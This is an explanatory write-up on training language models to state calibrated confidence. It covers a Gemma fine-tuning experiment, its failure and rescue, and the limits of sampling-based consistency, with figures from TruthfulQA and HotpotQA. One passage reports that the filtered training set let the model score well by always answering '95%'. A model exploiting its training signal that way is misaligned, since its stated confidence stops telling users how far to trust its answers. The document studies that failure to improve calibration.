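The researchers compare consistency to first-person knowledge, because a model can estimate its own consistency on any question from its own state. Accuracy tracking is more like third-person knowledge, a record of how the model has done on similar questions. The swapped-answer experiment fits this distinction, since a model that is shown no real answers can still learn such a record.

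### A failed attempt on Gemma and its rescue

The Gemma study tried to teach a model to report how often it answers a question correctly. The researcher sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and set the target confidence by how many were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Under the preregistered plan, training used only the 1,107 questions on which the model's most common answer was right, to avoid teaching it wrong answers.

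The plan failed, with AUROC falling from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. The filter had removed nearly all the low-confidence examples. Most of the remaining questions had a target of 95%, so the model could do well in training by writing "95%" every time.

In an unplanned follow-up, the researcher trained the model on all 2,000 questions, and AUROC on new trivia questions rose to 0.774. As a control, the researcher trained another model on the same answers with shuffled confidence targets, and its AUROC was 0.501. The improvement therefore came from matching confidence to the right questions, not from learning the format.

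The rescued model almost always reported a confidence of either 5% or 95%. Its answers were right 22.3% of the time at 5% confidence and 77.1% of the time at 95%, which implies an ECE of about 0.18. Accuracy was still 7.5 points below its original level. The probes on the original model also had a higher AUROC, so the trained model's reported confidence did not reflect all the information inside the model. The result comes from one small model and one training run, and needs replication.

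Despite its title, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* set its confidence targets by checking whether Gemma's answers were correct, not by measuring how often they agreed. If Gemma gave the same wrong answer ten times, agreement would be 100%, but the target would be 5%. The paper's ten-sample score, which had an AUROC of 0.999, also counts correct answers, so a user without an answer key could not calculate it.

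### Whether training removes the weakness of sampling

Sample agreement is equally high whether a model repeats a correct answer or an incorrect one. Suppose that for each of 1,000 questions, a model gives the same answer in every sample, and 800 of the answers are correct. Agreement is 100% on every question, so its ECE is 0.2 and its AUROC is 0.5. Grades that mark each answer as correct or incorrect add the missing information, at least for the subjects they cover.

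Suppose 200 of those questions come from a subject in which the model is right 40% of the time, and the other 800 from subjects in which it is right 90% of the time. With enough graded examples, the model could learn to state 40% for the first group and 90% for the second. Its ECE would fall to 0 and its AUROC would rise to 0.75, even though sampling would show no difference between the groups.

On an unfamiliar subject, the model has no such record. If it relies on consistency instead, as in the experiments by Yax and colleagues, training mostly reproduces the weakness of sampling, and the model will be confident in the errors it would repeat. Reporting confidence in a single pass still takes much less compute than drawing ten samples.

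Those experiments may make trained confidence look more limited than it is, because the models had no answer to examine. The swapped-answer test showed that a model can learn to use the answer when reporting confidence, and Llama's confidence was better after it answered than before. A model might report low confidence in a wrong answer even if it would give that answer every time.

TruthfulQA offers a partial test, because its questions invite common misconceptions that a model may repeat. Li and colleagues trained three models on HotpotQA and tested them on unfamiliar question sets, including TruthfulQA. Llama's ECE on TruthfulQA fell from 0.377 to 0.196, but its AUROC rose only from 0.543 to 0.574, so it had mostly become less confident overall. Ministral's AUROC rose from 0.554 to 0.691, so its confidence had also become better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

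The test is only partial because the researchers did not check which errors the models would repeat. To settle the question, a study would need to use subjects missing from the training data and test trained confidence separately on repeated errors, as Tan and colleagues did with P(True).
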